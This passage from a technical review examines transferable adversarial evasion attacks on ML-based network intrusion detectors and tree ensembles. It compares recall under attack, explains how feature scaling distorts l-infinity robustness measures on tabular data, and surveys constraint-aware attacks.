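*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) tests whether attacks on one network intrusion detector also work on others. The study uses 6.3 million traffic records, with features scaled to between 0 and 1. Alatawi altered malicious records with eight attacks on a neural network, then gave the same altered records to 14 other detectors. The eight attacks included ZOO and HopSkipJump, which queried only the neural network, not the trees.

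Recall is the share of malicious records that a detector catches. The study reports it for clean data and for a mixture of 230,879 ordinary malicious records and 205,224 altered ones. From these figures we can work out roughly how many altered records got through, to within about 2 percentage points:

| Detector | Recall, clean | Recall, mixture | Altered records that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
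| Random forest | 0.97 | 0.65 | 71% |
| Extra trees | 0.97 | 0.68 | 65% |
| CatBoost | 0.97 | 0.69 | 62% |
| XGBoost | 0.97 | 0.74 | 52% |
| LightGBM | 0.98 | 0.87 | 25% |

An outsider can thus get most altered records past a forest without querying it. The study gives the average success rate over all the undefended detectors as 0.41 in its abstract but 0.56 in its main text. The same calculation, applied to the average recall figures, gives 0.56.

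FGSM, PGD and DeepFool had median success rates between 0.82 and 0.88. Two versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that works, did much worse, as would be expected from the toy example. But DeepFool also looks for a small change, so overshooting the substitute's boundary can't fully explain the difference.

More optimisation on the substitute does not always help. In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026), a malware study, FGSM fooled a random forest in 18.9% of cases at a radius of 0.01, compared with 16.0% for PGD. The study attributes the difference to PGD overfitting its examples to the substitute.

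None of these success rates measures the target's $r^*$. LightGBM may have resisted the altered records because its boundaries differ from the neural network's, even if its nearest adversarial region is just as close as XGBoost's. The same caution applies to Alatawi's proposed defence, an ensemble of LightGBM models trained on altered records. It cut the success rate to 0.03, but the test used the same eight attacks as the training. A tree-aware attack on the ensemble would show whether it is also more robust to other changes.

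### What the distance means for tabular data

When a table mixes features such as ages, incomes and counts, the l-infinity distance depends on how the experimenter scales them. In an image, every feature is already a brightness on the same scale.

When features are scaled to between 0 and 1, a distance of 0.01 lets an attacker change every feature by up to 1% of its range. If ages run from 18 to 90 and incomes from 0 to 1 million, the attacker can change the age by about 9 months and the income by 10,000 at the same time. Adding a single customer with an income of 10 million would raise the allowed income change to 100,000 for every customer, even though the other customers' data is the same.

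Rescaling a feature and its thresholds together doesn't change the predictions of a tree ensemble, but it can change $r^*$. In the toy ensemble, $r^*$ is 3. If we divide $x_2$ and its threshold by 10, the nearest adversarial region is still A1, B3, C2, but $r^*$ falls to 1. If we multiply them by 10 instead, the nearest region becomes A2, B2, C2, and $r^*$ is 4. An attack that returns a point in A2, B2, C2 just past $x_1 = 4$ has a distance ratio of about 1.33 in the original ensemble, 4 after the division and 1 after the multiplication, although only the units of $x_2$ differ.

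The exact means of 0.222 for breast cancer and 0.004 for HIGGS therefore don't show that the first model is 55 times more robust. Comparisons between studies are even less reliable. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, the forest's accuracy on UNSW-NB15 falls almost to zero above a radius of 0.167 standard deviations. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, a radius of 0.167 would be a sixth of each feature's full range, which is often a much larger change.

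Small changes can also produce impossible records. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) found that ordinary HopSkipJump produced invalid category values, while a version restricted to valid records did not. Across the attacks tested, the extra step to keep records valid added little to the total time.

A model can still be easy to attack when its input features have to obey rules. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) tested random forests with an attack designed for tables with such rules. The attack lowered accuracy from 95.9% to 48.3% on one dataset, 64.6% to 27.5% on another, and 49.3% to 11.0% on a third.
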